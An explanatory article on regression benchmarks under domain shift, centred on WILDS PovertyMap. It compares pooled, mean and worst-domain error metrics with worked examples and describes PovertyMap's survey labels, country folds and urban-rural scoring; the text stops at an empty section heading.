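# Average and worst-domain error in regression benchmarks with domain shift: WILDS PovertyMap and the tasks reported with it

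## Domains, domain shift and where these regression tasks come from

In regression, a model predicts a number, such as a price or a rate. A regression benchmark with domain shift measures how well the model predicts for places, periods or groups of people missing from its training data. Poverty mapping is a typical case. Aid programmes need to know where poor households live, but surveys of household wealth are expensive. According to the WILDS website, at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of consumption or assets in most African countries, and seven countries had either never held one or had gone more than a decade between two. Satellite images are available for all of these countries, so researchers train a model on images from surveyed countries and apply it to countries without surveys.

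The model may do badly in countries without survey data, and nobody would notice. To estimate this risk beforehand, researchers use only countries with known wealth, keep some out of training, and compare the model's predictions for the held-out countries with the survey figures. Each country is a domain, meaning a labelled group of data points from one source. In other tasks, the domains are US states, calendar years or the periods in which houses were built.

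Papers usually report both the average error over the test data for such a test and the error on the test domain where the model does worst. Methods can rank differently on these two measures. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods on SkillCraft, a task of predicting the reaction times of computer game players at skill levels absent from training. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method that minimises average loss and ignores domains, came third by average error and last by worst-domain error.

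### Kinds of shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe all the data for a task as a mixture of domains. Every data point has an input x, a label y (the number to predict, in regression) and a domain d. Each domain has its own fixed distribution P_d, and the training and test data combine these distributions with different weights q:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

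Domain shift is a difference between the training and test weights of the domains. Suppose a dataset covers Angola, Kenya and Mali. If the training weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and the test weights are 0, 0 and 1, Mali appears only in the test data. Predicting well when no test domain occurs in training is called domain generalisation. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all occur in training but with different weights. For example, if the weights change from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in training to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the test, both test countries occur in training, but Kenya counts for much more in the test.

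For domain generalisation, Koh and colleagues typically want a low average error on the test distribution. For subpopulation shift, they want a low maximum error over the test domains, because a model can have a low average error and still do badly on a group that was rare in training. Some tasks combine the two kinds of shift. In poverty mapping, the test countries are absent from the training data, but both training and test countries have urban and rural areas, and a useful model has to work in both.

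Covariate shift concerns what differs between domains, whatever their weights. The inputs change, but the relation between input and label does not. One country might have more desert villages and another more ports, but places that look the same from above would be equally wealthy in both. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with concept shift, in which the relation itself changes. For example, metal roofs might be a sign of wealth in one country and of a government housing scheme in another.

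The mixture formula connects the two ideas. Within a mixture, the relation between input and label is itself a weighted average of the relations in the separate domains:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P_d(y \mid x), \qquad P(d \mid x) = \frac{q_d P_d(x)}{\sum_k q_k P_k(x)}$$

If P_d(y | x) is the same in every domain, the overall P(y | x) doesn't depend on the domain weights, so changing them produces at most covariate shift. If P_d(y | x) varies between domains, changing the weights generally also changes the overall P(y | x).

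When the relation between inputs and labels is the same in every domain and the model is scored by squared error, predicting the expected label for each input is optimal in every domain. In principle, a single model could then have the lowest average error and the lowest error in each domain. Wu and colleagues point out that under concept shift, no shared predictor is optimal in every domain. Improving accuracy in one domain can then reduce it in another, and the choice between average and worst-domain error may determine which model looks better.

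Researchers disagree on which kind of shift these tasks contain. Yao and colleagues build their theory on covariate shift and interpret their results, including those on poverty mapping, as evidence of robustness to it. Wu and colleagues list poverty estimation among real-world datasets with concept shift. A low test score doesn't show which kind of shift is present, since either could cause it. But covariate shift assumes a fixed relation between inputs and label, which is a strong assumption for tasks made of social statistics. Wu and colleagues note that concept shift is especially common in tabular data, where variables that influence the label are often missing from the table.

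### WILDS and its one regression task

WILDS is a Stanford University collection of datasets for studying shifts that arise in real use. Sagawa (2020) announced the first version, which had seven datasets, in *WILDS v1.0 Release* in December 2020. The paper that Koh and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021 describes ten datasets.

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets by three criteria. Models trained in the ordinary way had to do substantially worse out of distribution (on data from a different distribution than the training data) than in distribution (on data from the same distribution). The split and the measure had to reflect a real application, and they worked these out with specialists in each field. The problem also had to be solvable in principle, so every training set contains several domains and labels each data point with its domain for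 the learning algorithm to use.

The first criterion makes WILDS a poor guide to how often domain shift reduces performance. Koh and colleagues also examined candidate datasets in which the shift caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for driving in different locations and sentiment prediction for Yelp reviews by different users, and left them out. Because the datasets they kept all show a drop, WILDS is a good place to look for methods that recover the lost performance.

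PovertyMap is the only one of the ten datasets with a single number as its label. Five of the datasets are pure domain generalisation tasks: naming the animal in a photo from a new camera trap, finding tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital, identifying the genetic treatment that cells received in a new experimental batch, predicting 128 yes-or-no laboratory results for molecules of a new structure, and drawing boxes round wheat heads in images from new countries. One is a subpopulation shift task, on toxicity in online comments that mention particular demographic groups. The other four are hybrids of the two types and cover land use in satellite images, code completion, Amazon reviews and poverty mapping. The Amazon labels are star ratings from 1 to 5, but the benchmark treats them as classes.

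PovertyMap is the only regression task in WILDS. It has 19,669 satellite images from 23 African countries, each labeled with a real-valued index of asset wealth from household surveys. A domain is a country combined with a type of area, urban or rural, which makes 46 domains. The main score, however, is the lower of two correlations, one over all the urban test images and one over all the rural ones. A "worst" result on PovertyMap therefore refers to the worse type of area and does not identify the country where the model fails most.

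WILDS has added no regression task since. Version 2.0, announced in December 2021 (Koh, 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release*), added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, including PovertyMap, so that researchers could also test methods that learn from images without wealth figures. According to the WILDS release notes, the labelled data and the measures did not change, so older PovertyMap results remain comparable with newer ones. The release also added a loader for DomainNet, an existing image classification dataset.

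The software package, now at version 2.0.1, still lists ten datasets. Its page has a notice that the WILDS leaderboard "is no longer actively maintained", although the project's website still describes WILDS as actively maintained. The team has moved the data downloads to Hugging Face, with the same contents and splits. There is no longer a central, current list of results, so anyone looking for the best score on PovertyMap has to search separate papers, whose research teams tuned and reran the competing methods in their own ways.

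### The tasks from outside WILDS

WILDS has only one regression task, so researchers who study regression have had to find others. Two come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. Communities and Crime, usually called Crime, combines 1990 US census data, a 1990 survey of law enforcement agencies and 1995 FBI crime data. The model receives 122 attributes of a community, such as median family income, and predicts its rate of violent crime. SkillCraft comes from a study of how players of a real-time strategy game develop expertise. The model receives 17 measurements of a player's behaviour and predicts how quickly the player acts after turning to a new part of the game.

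Crime and SkillCraft became domain-shift tasks when researchers picked one column in each to serve as the domain. Yao and colleagues used the state for Crime, with 31 states for training, six for validation (choosing the model's settings) and nine for testing. For SkillCraft they used the player's league, a rank by skill, with four leagues for training, one for validation and three for testing. These splits were not screened as the WILDS datasets were, so ordinary training may not lose accuracy because of the shift. A gap between average and worst-domain error does not prove such a loss either, because some states may be harder to predict even when the training data includes them.

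The drug-target interaction (DTI) task comes from Therapeutics Data Commons, a collection of machine learning datasets for drug development. The model predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Each domain is a year. The model trains on data from 2013 to 2018 and predicts for 2019 and 2020, which matches how a laboratory would use it.

Yao and colleagues tested C-Mixup, a method that creates extra training examples by blending pairs with similar labels, and reported its results on PovertyMap, Crime, SkillCraft and DTI in one table. Later papers reuse that table, which is the main reason such different tasks now appear together. The table also includes an artificial task, in which a model predicts the rotation of clothing pictures whose colour gives a misleading clue, but Yao and colleagues report only an average for it.

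Yao and colleagues ran the methods on Crime, SkillCraft and DTI themselves, repeating each run with three seeds (numbers that fix the randomness of a training run). They copied most of the PovertyMap results from WILDS, so that column largely compares their own runs of C-Mixup with another team's scores. The spread for PovertyMap comes from five folds, which are different ways of dividing the countries into training, validation and test sets. It therefore includes variation from which countries are in the test set, whereas the spread over seeds on the other tasks reflects only the randomness of training.

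The house-price task is not in the table and has a different source, public records of house sales that include the year of construction. Researchers group the houses by building period, train a model on prices from some periods, and use it to predict prices for houses from other periods. The records have no official division into periods, so they define their own for each study.

The overview below describes the Crime, SkillCraft and DTI tasks as Yao and colleagues used them. R is the correlation between predictions and true values (higher is better), and RMSE is the root mean squared error (lower is better).

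| Task | Input | Label | Domain | Test domains | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Satellite image with 8 channels | Asset wealth index | Country, and urban or rural area | 4 or 5 countries per fold, scored as 2 groups (urban and rural) | R |
| Crime | 122 attributes of a community | Violent crimes per head, scaled from 0 to 1 | US state | 9 | RMSE |
| Drug-target interaction | Molecule and protein | Binding activity score | Year | 2 | R |
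| House prices | Attributes of a house | Sale price | Building period | Depends on how the study divides the years | Squared error, often as RMSE |
| SkillCraft | 17 measurements of a player | Delay before first action, in milliseconds | Player's league | 3 | RMSE |

The number of test domains affects how informative a worst-domain result is. On Crime, it is the result for the worst of nine states, so one unusual state can determine it. On DTI, it is the result for the worse of two years, which will often be close to the average. For ordinary training, Yao and colleagues report an average R of 0.464 and a worst-year R of 0.429. On PovertyMap, the worst score is taken over urban and rural areas, both of which occur in training. A good worst score there means that the method does well in both types of area in new countries, while on Crime it means that the method does well in every unseen state.

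## How average and worst-domain error are computed, and how they can disagree

Each of the five tasks uses either RMSE or R to measure fit. A method's reported score also depends on how the paper combines results from several test domains and training runs. Papers often don't describe this step, although it can determine which method ranks first.

### RMSE and R

Suppose the test data has n points. Point i has the true value y_i, and the model predicts ŷ_i for it. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error:

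$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

RMSE has the same unit as the label. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 1.

R is the Pearson correlation between predictions and true values. With ȳ for the mean of the true values and m for the mean of the predictions, the formula is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - m)(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

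R lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the predictions rise and fall with the true values, regardless of the predictions' level and scale. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts 11, 12 and 13, R is 1, while the RMSE is 10. Such an offset may not matter to an aid agency that only wants to rank villages from poorest to richest, but it matters a great deal to one that pays every household below a fixed level of wealth.

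The difference matters under domain shift because a model may be wrong by a constant amount in a new country. If it overestimates the wealth of every village in Mali equally, R within Mali doesn't change, but the RMSE rises.

### Pooled, mean and worst-domain error

Now suppose that the test data has D domains, and that domain d has n_d points and an RMSE of its own, RMSE_d. Pooled RMSE ignores the domain labels and applies the formula to all points at once. This is equivalent to weighting each domain's mean squared error by its share of the points and then taking the square root:

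$$\text{Pooled RMSE} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{n_d}{n}\,\text{RMSE}_d^2}$$

Mean domain RMSE gives every domain the same weight, and worst-domain RMSE is the largest of the domain figures:

$$\text{Mean domain RMSE} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\text{RMSE}_d \qquad\qquad \text{Worst-domain RMSE} = \max_{d}\,\text{RMSE}_d$$

The same three options exist for R, except that the worst domain is the one with the lowest R.

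The table below compares two invented models, A and B, on three domains of very different sizes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE in domain 1 (800 points) | 4 | 3.5 |
| RMSE in domain 2 (150 points) | 6 | 5.5 |
| RMSE in domain 3 (50 points) | 12 | 13 |
| Pooled RMSE | 5.04 | 4.77 |
| Mean domain RMSE | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Worst-domain RMSE | 12 | 13 |

For model A, the pooled figure comes from this calculation:

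$$\sqrt{\frac{800 \times 4^2 + 150 \times 6^2 + 50 \times 12^2}{1000}} = \sqrt{25.4} \approx 5.04$$

B has the lower pooled error, A has the lower worst-domain error, and the two tie on mean domain error, even though the models are the same in every row. B's error is slightly lower in the two domains that hold 950 of the 1,000 points and higher in the domain that holds the other 50.

Someone who saw only A's pooled RMSE of 5.04 would have no reason to suspect an RMSE of 12 in the third domain. That domain holds only 5% of the points, so it has little influence on the pooled RMSE even though A's error there is three times its error in the largest domain. B's RMSE in the third domain could rise from 13 to 14.8, and its pooled RMSE would still be lower than A's.

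The mean domain RMSE is more sensitive to the third domain, which now has a third of the weight. But a model with an error of 7.33 in all three domains would have the same mean. If all domains are the same size, pooled RMSE can't be lower than mean domain RMSE, because squaring gives extra weight to the domains with large errors. A pooled RMSE below the mean, as in this example, therefore shows that the smaller domains tend to have the larger errors.

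A and B tie at 7.33 when a researcher takes the square root within each domain before averaging. Averaging the three mean squared errors first and then taking the root gives 8.08 for A and 8.40 for B, so A has the lower error.

Pooled RMSE always lies between the best and the worst domain's RMSE. Pooled R can fall outside the range of the domains' R values because it also depends on differences between domains. On PovertyMap, pooled R is higher than R within either urban or rural areas. Pooled R therefore can't be used as a substitute for the typical R within a domain.

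### Averaging over seeds and folds

Researchers usually train each method several times with different seeds and report an average. They can average over domains or seeds first and get the same mean domain error, but the worst-domain error can depend on whether they pick the worst domain before or after averaging over seeds.

Let e_{s,d} be the error in domain d of the run with seed s, and let S be the number of seeds. One option is to find the worst domain in each run and average those figures. Another is to average each domain's error over the seeds and then pick the worst domain. The result of finding the worst domain first is never lower:

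$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_d e_{s,d} \;\ge\; \max_d \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} e_{s,d}$$

In each run, the worst error is at least as high as the error in any given domain. The average of the worst errors is therefore at least as high as every domain's average error, including the highest. It equals the highest domain average only if a single domain is the worst, or ties for worst, in every run.

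Suppose a method has errors of 10 in Ohio and 14 in Utah with one seed, and 14 in Ohio and 10 in Utah with another. The worst error in each run is 14, so averaging the worst errors over the two runs gives 14. If each state's error is averaged over the runs first, both states have an error of 12, so the worst is 12. A second method with an error of 12 in both states and both runs would score 12 either way. It would beat the first method by two points under the first procedure and tie with it under the second.

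Averaging the models' worst-domain errors estimates how badly a single model does in its worst domain, which is the more relevant measure for anyone who plans to train only one. Averaging each domain's error across models first is more useful for checking whether a method consistently fails in a particular domain.

The inequality is reversed for R, because a lower R is worse. For example, in the PovertyMap results that Koh and colleagues report for ordinary training, R in new countries averages 0.46 in rural areas and 0.59 in urban areas over the five folds. Their main score, which takes the lower R in each fold before averaging, is 0.45, slightly below the rural average, probably because urban areas had the lower R in at least one fold.

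### The WILDS conventions

Koh and colleagues use worst-case performance for subpopulation shift, citing many findings that standard models do badly on under-represented groups of people. They give less justification for using average error in domain generalisation. Presumably the test hospitals or cameras represent many others where the model might later be used, and none matters more than the rest.

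Even within WILDS, "average" refers to several calculations. For tumour tissue and genetic treatments, the score is the share of correct answers over all test images. For camera-trap photos, it is an average over species, so that rare and endangered animals count as much as common ones. For molecules, it is an average over the 128 laboratory results. For wheat, Koh and colleagues average over the sessions in which the photos were taken, which are its domains, because some sessions produced many more images than others. Wheat is the only domain generalisation dataset whose score is a mean of the scores for each domain.

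The code completion score counts only the names of classes and methods. Developers mainly use completion for these names, and an average over all code would give most weight to common elements such as punctuation, which are rarely a problem. Moving to new code repositories lowers accuracy on the names from 75.4% to 67.9%, a larger drop than the one from 74.5% to 69.6% on all code.

Three datasets are scored on their worst group. On toxic comments, ordinary training reaches 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst demographic group. Koh and colleagues give a land-use example with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer training images. The score is the lower figure, 32.8%. For PovertyMap, they take the lower of the urban and rural correlations because earlier work had found wealth especially hard to predict within these two groups.

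The Amazon score is a compromise between an average and a worst case. The model predicts star ratings for reviewers who are not in the training data. Koh and colleagues compute its accuracy for each reviewer separately and report the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten reviewers get at least this accuracy. They took this measure from federated learning, in which many users' devices train a model together and researchers commonly report such percentiles to encourage good results on most devices.

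The accuracy for the single worst reviewer would be a poor score because there are hundreds of reviewers and each one in the test set has only 75 reviews, so some accuracies are low by chance. With ordinary training, accuracy averages 71.9% but ranges from 12% to 100% between reviewers, and the 10th percentile is 53.8%. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Chance therefore explains only part of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile.

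Small samples also make the score coarse, because classifying one more or one fewer review correctly changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A half-point difference between methods, such as 53.8% against 53.3%, can come from a single review in a single run.

### The case for each measure

The choice between average and worst-domain error depends on whom the errors affect, how often each domain will occur, and whether future domains will resemble the test domains.

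Pooled error gives each prediction equal weight, whatever its domain. The argument for using it depends on three assumptions: an error of a given size does the same harm in every domain, less harm in one domain can make up for more in another, and future cases will come from the domains in the same proportions as the test points. If these hold and harm grows with the square of the error, the model with the lowest pooled error will do the least harm per prediction on average.

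The assumption about proportions is often the weakest. In the example above, B keeps its lead only while the third domain supplies less than about 14% of cases, if the other two keep their ratio of 800 to 150. The third domain's share of the test data is 5%, but that may only reflect how much data somebody collected. If a survey visits more villages in one country, that country gets more weight, regardless of how many poor people live there. The assumption that gains in one domain make up for losses in another can also fail, because households that miss out on aid when the model does badly in their country gain nothing from its accuracy elsewhere.

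Mean domain error gives each domain equal weight, regardless of how many examples it contains. If the test domains are a random sample from the same source as future domains, and each future domain matters equally, it estimates the expected error in a new domain. This suits domain generalisation well. A government without a recent survey wants to know how the model is likely to perform in a country absent from its training data, and the number of test images from each of the other countries is irrelevant to that.

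But the result depends on how the data are divided into domains. Splitting a state in two and treating each half as a domain doubles the state's weight in the mean but leaves pooled error unchanged. Treating domains as a random sample also suits some tasks better than others. Koh and colleagues assigned countries to the PovertyMap splits at random, whereas the test years for drug-target interaction are the latest ones, and the years that follow may differ from them systematically.

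There are two separate arguments for worst-domain error. One is about fairness: if different people live in different domains, a gain for the majority may not justify a large error for a minority. The other is about ignorance of the future mix. Suppose nobody knows the weights w_d with which the domains will occur. The highest mean squared error (MSE) that any mix can produce is the MSE of the worst domain:

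$$\max_{w}\;\sum_d w_d\,\text{MSE}_d \;=\; \max_d\,\text{MSE}_d \qquad \text{with } w_d \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_d w_d = 1$$

Ignoring sampling error, A's expected RMSE is at most 12 for any mix of the three domains, because the least favourable mix comes entirely from A's worst domain, where its RMSE is 12. The same bound for B is 13.

This guarantee covers new mixes of the same domains, which is the problem in subpopulation shift, but it doesn't cover new domains. If the test domains and the next domain are random draws from the same source, the next one has a 1/(D+1) chance of being worse than all D test domains. The chance is one in ten with nine test domains and one in four with three. In domain generalisation, the worst-domain error therefore indicates how high the error can get, but the true limit may be higher.

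The main objection to worst-domain error is that it ignores every other domain. A model with an RMSE of 11.9 in all three domains would beat A on this measure, but few people would choose it, because its error would be about three times as high as A's for 800 of the 1,000 points. Worst-domain error can also be high because of sampling error in a small domain, or because the domain is hard for any model.

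Researchers can soften the worst case by limiting the shifts they guard against. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, explain this for linear regression, where a model predicts y as a weighted sum of its inputs X with coefficients b. The cautious approach is to choose the coefficients with the lowest worst-case error over a whole class 𝒫 of distributions:

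$$b = \arg\min_b \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\big[(y - X^\top b)^2\big]$$

If 𝒫 includes every possible intervention on the inputs, the solution depends only on causal relations. It is robust, but its predictions are conservative on data like the training data. Ordinary least squares, the linear version of ERM, is optimal on data like the training data but can have arbitrarily large errors elsewhere. Anchor regression, which Schneider and colleagues build on, covers only shifts up to a chosen strength. The chosen strength determines how much average accuracy the method gives up for protection against larger shifts.

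A percentile is a similar compromise in evaluation. It suits cases with many domains, where a few very low scores are bound to occur by chance. But it doesn't reflect how poorly the model does on the domains below the cut-off. The Amazon score would be the same if the model got every rating wrong for the reviewers in the lowest tenth. With only two or three test domains, a percentile has little advantage over the worst case.

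Mean domain error most directly measures how a method does in new countries or states, as long as the test domains are reasonably typical. Worst-domain error is a useful addition, particularly when the errors affect different people in each domain. Pooled error is the right choice when the test data has the same mix of domains as the intended use, but researchers would have to show that the mix matches for each task.

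### What "average" means in the C-Mixup results

Yao and colleagues do not define "average" in the main text of their C-Mixup paper. Its meaning is clearest for PovertyMap, where it is the correlation R over all test images in a fold, averaged over the five folds. They copied most of the PovertyMap results from WILDS, and their averages for three methods, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.75, match the overall correlations that Koh and colleagues report. The overall correlation can't be the mean of the urban and rural figures, because for ordinary training it is 0.78, which is higher than both.

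It remains unclear how the average is defined for Crime, SkillCraft and drug-target interaction. The guide that Yao and colleagues published with their code lists the commands for running each task but does not define the average either. It shows that these three tasks share one main script, while PovertyMap has separate code built on WILDS. The definition is therefore probably the same for all three tasks but may differ for PovertyMap.

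The published figures are consistent with both ways of computing the average. On SkillCraft, Yao and colleagues report an average RMSE of 5.887 and a worst-domain RMSE of 10.182 for ordinary training. If the average is the mean of the three test leagues, the other two leagues must have an average RMSE of about 3.7. If it is pooled over all test players, the worst league can contain at most about a third of them, because otherwise its squared errors alone would exceed the total for all players.

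Schneider and colleagues repeated these three tasks to test Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA), which creates extra training examples by moving data points towards or away from the centre of a cluster of similar points. Their text refers to "the RMSE" beside the worst-domain RMSE, which suggests pooled error, but the caption of their results table has "average RMSE across domains in the test data", which suggests mean domain error. The caption also describes the worst result as the worst within-domain RMSE "over three different seeds". This could mean the average of each run's worst-domain error, the worst of the seed-averaged domain errors, or the highest domain error in any run. An average over runs fits best, because their appendix gives standard deviations for the results.

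Schneider and colleagues probably used the same definition of the average as Yao and colleagues, since they ran C-Mixup and ordinary training with the code that Yao and colleagues had released. If so, comparisons between methods within either table are fair under either reading, because each method's average is calculated the same way. The uncertainty does affect what the average column shows about small domains. If the average is pooled error, a method could improve its average on Crime by doing better in the states with the most communities while getting worse in most of the others.

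## PovertyMap: predicting wealth from satellite images in unseen countries

PovertyMap tests whether a model can use a satellite image to estimate the wealth of a village or neighbourhood in a country absent from its training data. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) assembled the images and survey figures for their study of Africa, *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, and Koh and colleagues adapted them for WILDS.

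### From household surveys to a wealth index

Survey figures are scarce because interviews are expensive. Yeh and colleagues calculate that, at current rates, an African household will take part in a survey of living standards less than once in 1,000 years, about a hundredth as often as a US household. Satellites take a cloud-free picture of the African household's location about once a week.

The labels come from the Demographic and Health Surveys. Between 2009 and 2016, interviewers asked more than 500,000 households at 19,669 locations in 23 countries which assets they owned. Each location is roughly a rural village or an urban neighbourhood, with about 25 households surveyed.

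To turn the answers into one number, Yeh and colleagues pooled all the households and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. The label y for a location is the average of this sum over its H surveyed households:

$$y = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k} w_k\, a_{hk}$$

Here a_hk is household h's answer about asset k, and w_k is its weight. The weights are the same for every country and year, so households with the same possessions get the same score in Angola and in Mali. This assumes that each asset indicates wealth equally well in every country and year. When Yeh and colleagues let the weights differ by country and year, they got very similar estimates, so the index is probably not a large source of concept shift. The relation between images and assets may still differ between countries. For example, healthy crops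 may be a sign of rural wealth, but Koh and colleagues point out that crop health also depends on the climate and on what farmers grow.

Assets are a steadier sign of long-run living standards than spending, and they need no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates. But they measure something different from spending, and in the few countries with data on both, the asset index explains about half of the variation in the logarithm of household consumption.

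The labels also contain noise that no model can predict. An average over 25 households depends on which households the interviewers happened to visit. To protect privacy, the survey organisers move the recorded coordinates at random, by up to 2 km in urban areas and up to 10 km in rural ones. Each image covers a square 6.72 km wide, so its edges are 3.36 km from the centre, and a rural village can lie outside its image. This may be one reason models do worse in rural areas.

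Yeh and colleagues tested how much noise in the surveys matters by comparing the survey figures and their model's predictions with independent census data from eight countries, averaged over districts. The survey figures correlated only slightly better with the census than the predictions did, so some of the model's apparent error is probably error in the surveys.

### Images, splits and folds

Each image is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with eight channels. Seven are bands of light measured by Landsat satellites, with each pixel covering 30 by 30 metres. The eighth comes from a separate satellite and records how bright the area is at night, which earlier research had linked to wealth.

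The dataset is small by the standards of image recognition, so Koh and colleagues use five folds, each with different held-out countries. Each fold divides the data as follows:

| Part of the data | Countries | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 13 or 14 | About 10,000 |
| Validation, seen countries | The same 13 or 14 | About 1,000 |
| Test, seen countries | The same 13 or 14 | About 1,000 |
| Validation, unseen countries | 4 or 5 others | About 4,000 |
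| Test, unseen countries | Another 4 or 5 | About 4,000 |

All five parts contain both urban and rural places. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists the held-out countries for one fold, fold A. The test countries are Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Mali and Rwanda, and the validation countries are Benin, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Researchers can use the validation countries to decide when to stop training without looking at results for the test countries.

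The test images from seen countries are a random sample, so some overlap with training images of nearby places. Neighbouring villages tend to be similarly wealthy, and a model can exploit this by memorising the area. Koh and colleagues consider this reasonable, because memorising becomes more workable as surveys cover more of a country. Yeh and colleagues made sure that training and test images did not overlap in their tests within countries, and they found a much smaller drop in performance in new countries than Koh and colleagues did. The gap between seen and unseen countries in PovertyMap therefore comes both from differences between countries and from the lack of labelled villages nearby.

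### The official measure

Koh and colleagues compute the urban and the rural correlation over all the test countries in a fold f together, and average the lower of the two over the folds:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{f=1}^{5}\min\!\left(R_f^{\text{urban}},\, R_f^{\text{rural}}\right)$$

They also report the overall correlation.

Papers that list PovertyMap beside tasks such as Crime often present the official score as a worst-domain or "worst within-domain" R. This is misleading, because each of the two correlations pools data from four or five countries. A model could fail in one country, or in one domain such as rural Mali, and still get a respectable score.

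Mixing countries also affects which errors change the correlation. If a model overestimates the wealth of villages only in Mali, the rural correlation usually changes, because the predictions for those villages rise relative to the predictions for villages in the other countries.

The group with the lower R doesn't necessarily have the larger errors, either. For predictions with the right average and scale, R depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of true wealth in the group:

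$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\text{variance of true wealth}}$$

Suppose the RMSE is 0.40 in both urban and rural areas, but the standard deviation of true wealth is 0.50 in urban areas and 0.45 in rural ones. The correlations are then 0.60 and 0.46. These figures are invented, but the correlations are close to those that ordinary training achieves on PovertyMap, so a small difference in spread would be enough to explain the gap between the urban and rural correlations. The RMSE for each group would show whether it does, but WILDS doesn't include that among its metrics for this dataset.

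### Ordinary training in seen and unseen countries

Koh and colleagues trained the baseline, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network called ResNet-18, by ERM to minimise squared error. It has an overall R of 0.78 and an official score of 0.45 in unseen countries, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06 across the folds. The figures for seen countries are 0.82 and 0.57, so the overall correlation is 0.04 lower in unseen countries and the official score is 0.12 lower. Three methods designed for robustness to domain shift did no better than ERM in the test countries on either measure.

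The scores for the validation countries are slightly higher, at 0.80 and 0.51, even though these countries are also absent from training. Some of this difference is expected, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when the model did best in the validation countries. A rerun of ERM that reached 0.80 and 0.50 in the test countries would be within one standard deviation of the published result, so it would not be evidence of a better training procedure.

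Wealth might simply be harder to predict in the test countries. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of images drawn from all 23 countries. The table shows both models' correlations.

| Countries in the training data | Countries in the test data | Overall R | Rural R | Urban R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | The same 13 or 14 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 13 or 14 | 4 or 5 unseen | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
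| All 23 | The same 13 or 14 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All 23 | The same 4 or 5, now seen | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

When the training data includes the test countries, the model does as well in them as in the others. The drop therefore comes from their absence in training, not from their being inherently harder. The drop is largest in rural areas, where training on all 23 countries raises R in the test countries from 0.46 to 0.60, while overall R rises only from 0.78 to 0.83. Some of this gain may again come from labelled villages close to the test villages.

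The spread over folds includes differences between the sets of countries, so it can be misleading when comparing methods. Urban R has a standard deviation of 0.11 in the test countries, against 0.04 in seen countries. Two methods can both have a wide spread even if one does better in all five folds. Comparing them fold by fold is a better test than checking whether their spreads overlap, because it removes the differences in difficulty between folds.

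### Why overall R is higher than R within either group

The overall correlation is much higher than the rural and urban ones because cities and towns are richer than the countryside. Average urban wealth is above zero on the index in all 23 countries, and average rural wealth is below zero in most of them. A model can therefore predict a good deal about wealth just by distinguishing urban from rural areas, which raises the overall correlation but not the correlation within either group.

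The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the total variance of true wealth be 1. The difference between the urban and rural averages accounts for a share b of it, and differences within the two groups account for the remaining 1 − b. Suppose that the model predicts both averages perfectly and has a correlation of r within each group. Suppose also that its predictions have the right scale, so that places with a prediction one point higher are one point wealthier on average. Within the groups, the variance of the predictions is then (1 − b)r², and so is their covariance with true wealth. Adding the part between the groups gives the totals:

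$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}) = \text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y) = b + (1-b)\,r^2$$

The overall correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

$$R = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(y)}} = \sqrt{b + (1-b)\,r^2}$$

As an illustration, let the urban-rural difference account for half the variance and let r be 0.5 in both groups:

$$R = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.25} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1.25}{2}} \approx 0.79$$

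A model that could only distinguish towns from villages, with an r of 0 within each group, would still have an overall R of 0.71. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 would substantially help anyone who has to choose between villages, but it would raise overall R only from 0.79 to 0.82.

The assumption that b is one half roughly fits the data. Replacing r² in the formula with the average of the squared urban and rural correlations gives a share between 0.45 and 0.5 for each row of the table above. This check is rough because it assumes that wealth varies equally within the two groups and that the model predicts the group averages perfectly.

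Models can also achieve much of the overall correlation with little more than a measure of night lights. Yeh and colleagues found that a network trained on night lights alone did almost as well as one that also had daytime images. A simple method that looks up the wealth of places with similar night lights also came close. Night lights help within rural areas too. When Koh and colleagues removed the night-light channel, R in unseen countries fell by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas.

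### Results by country

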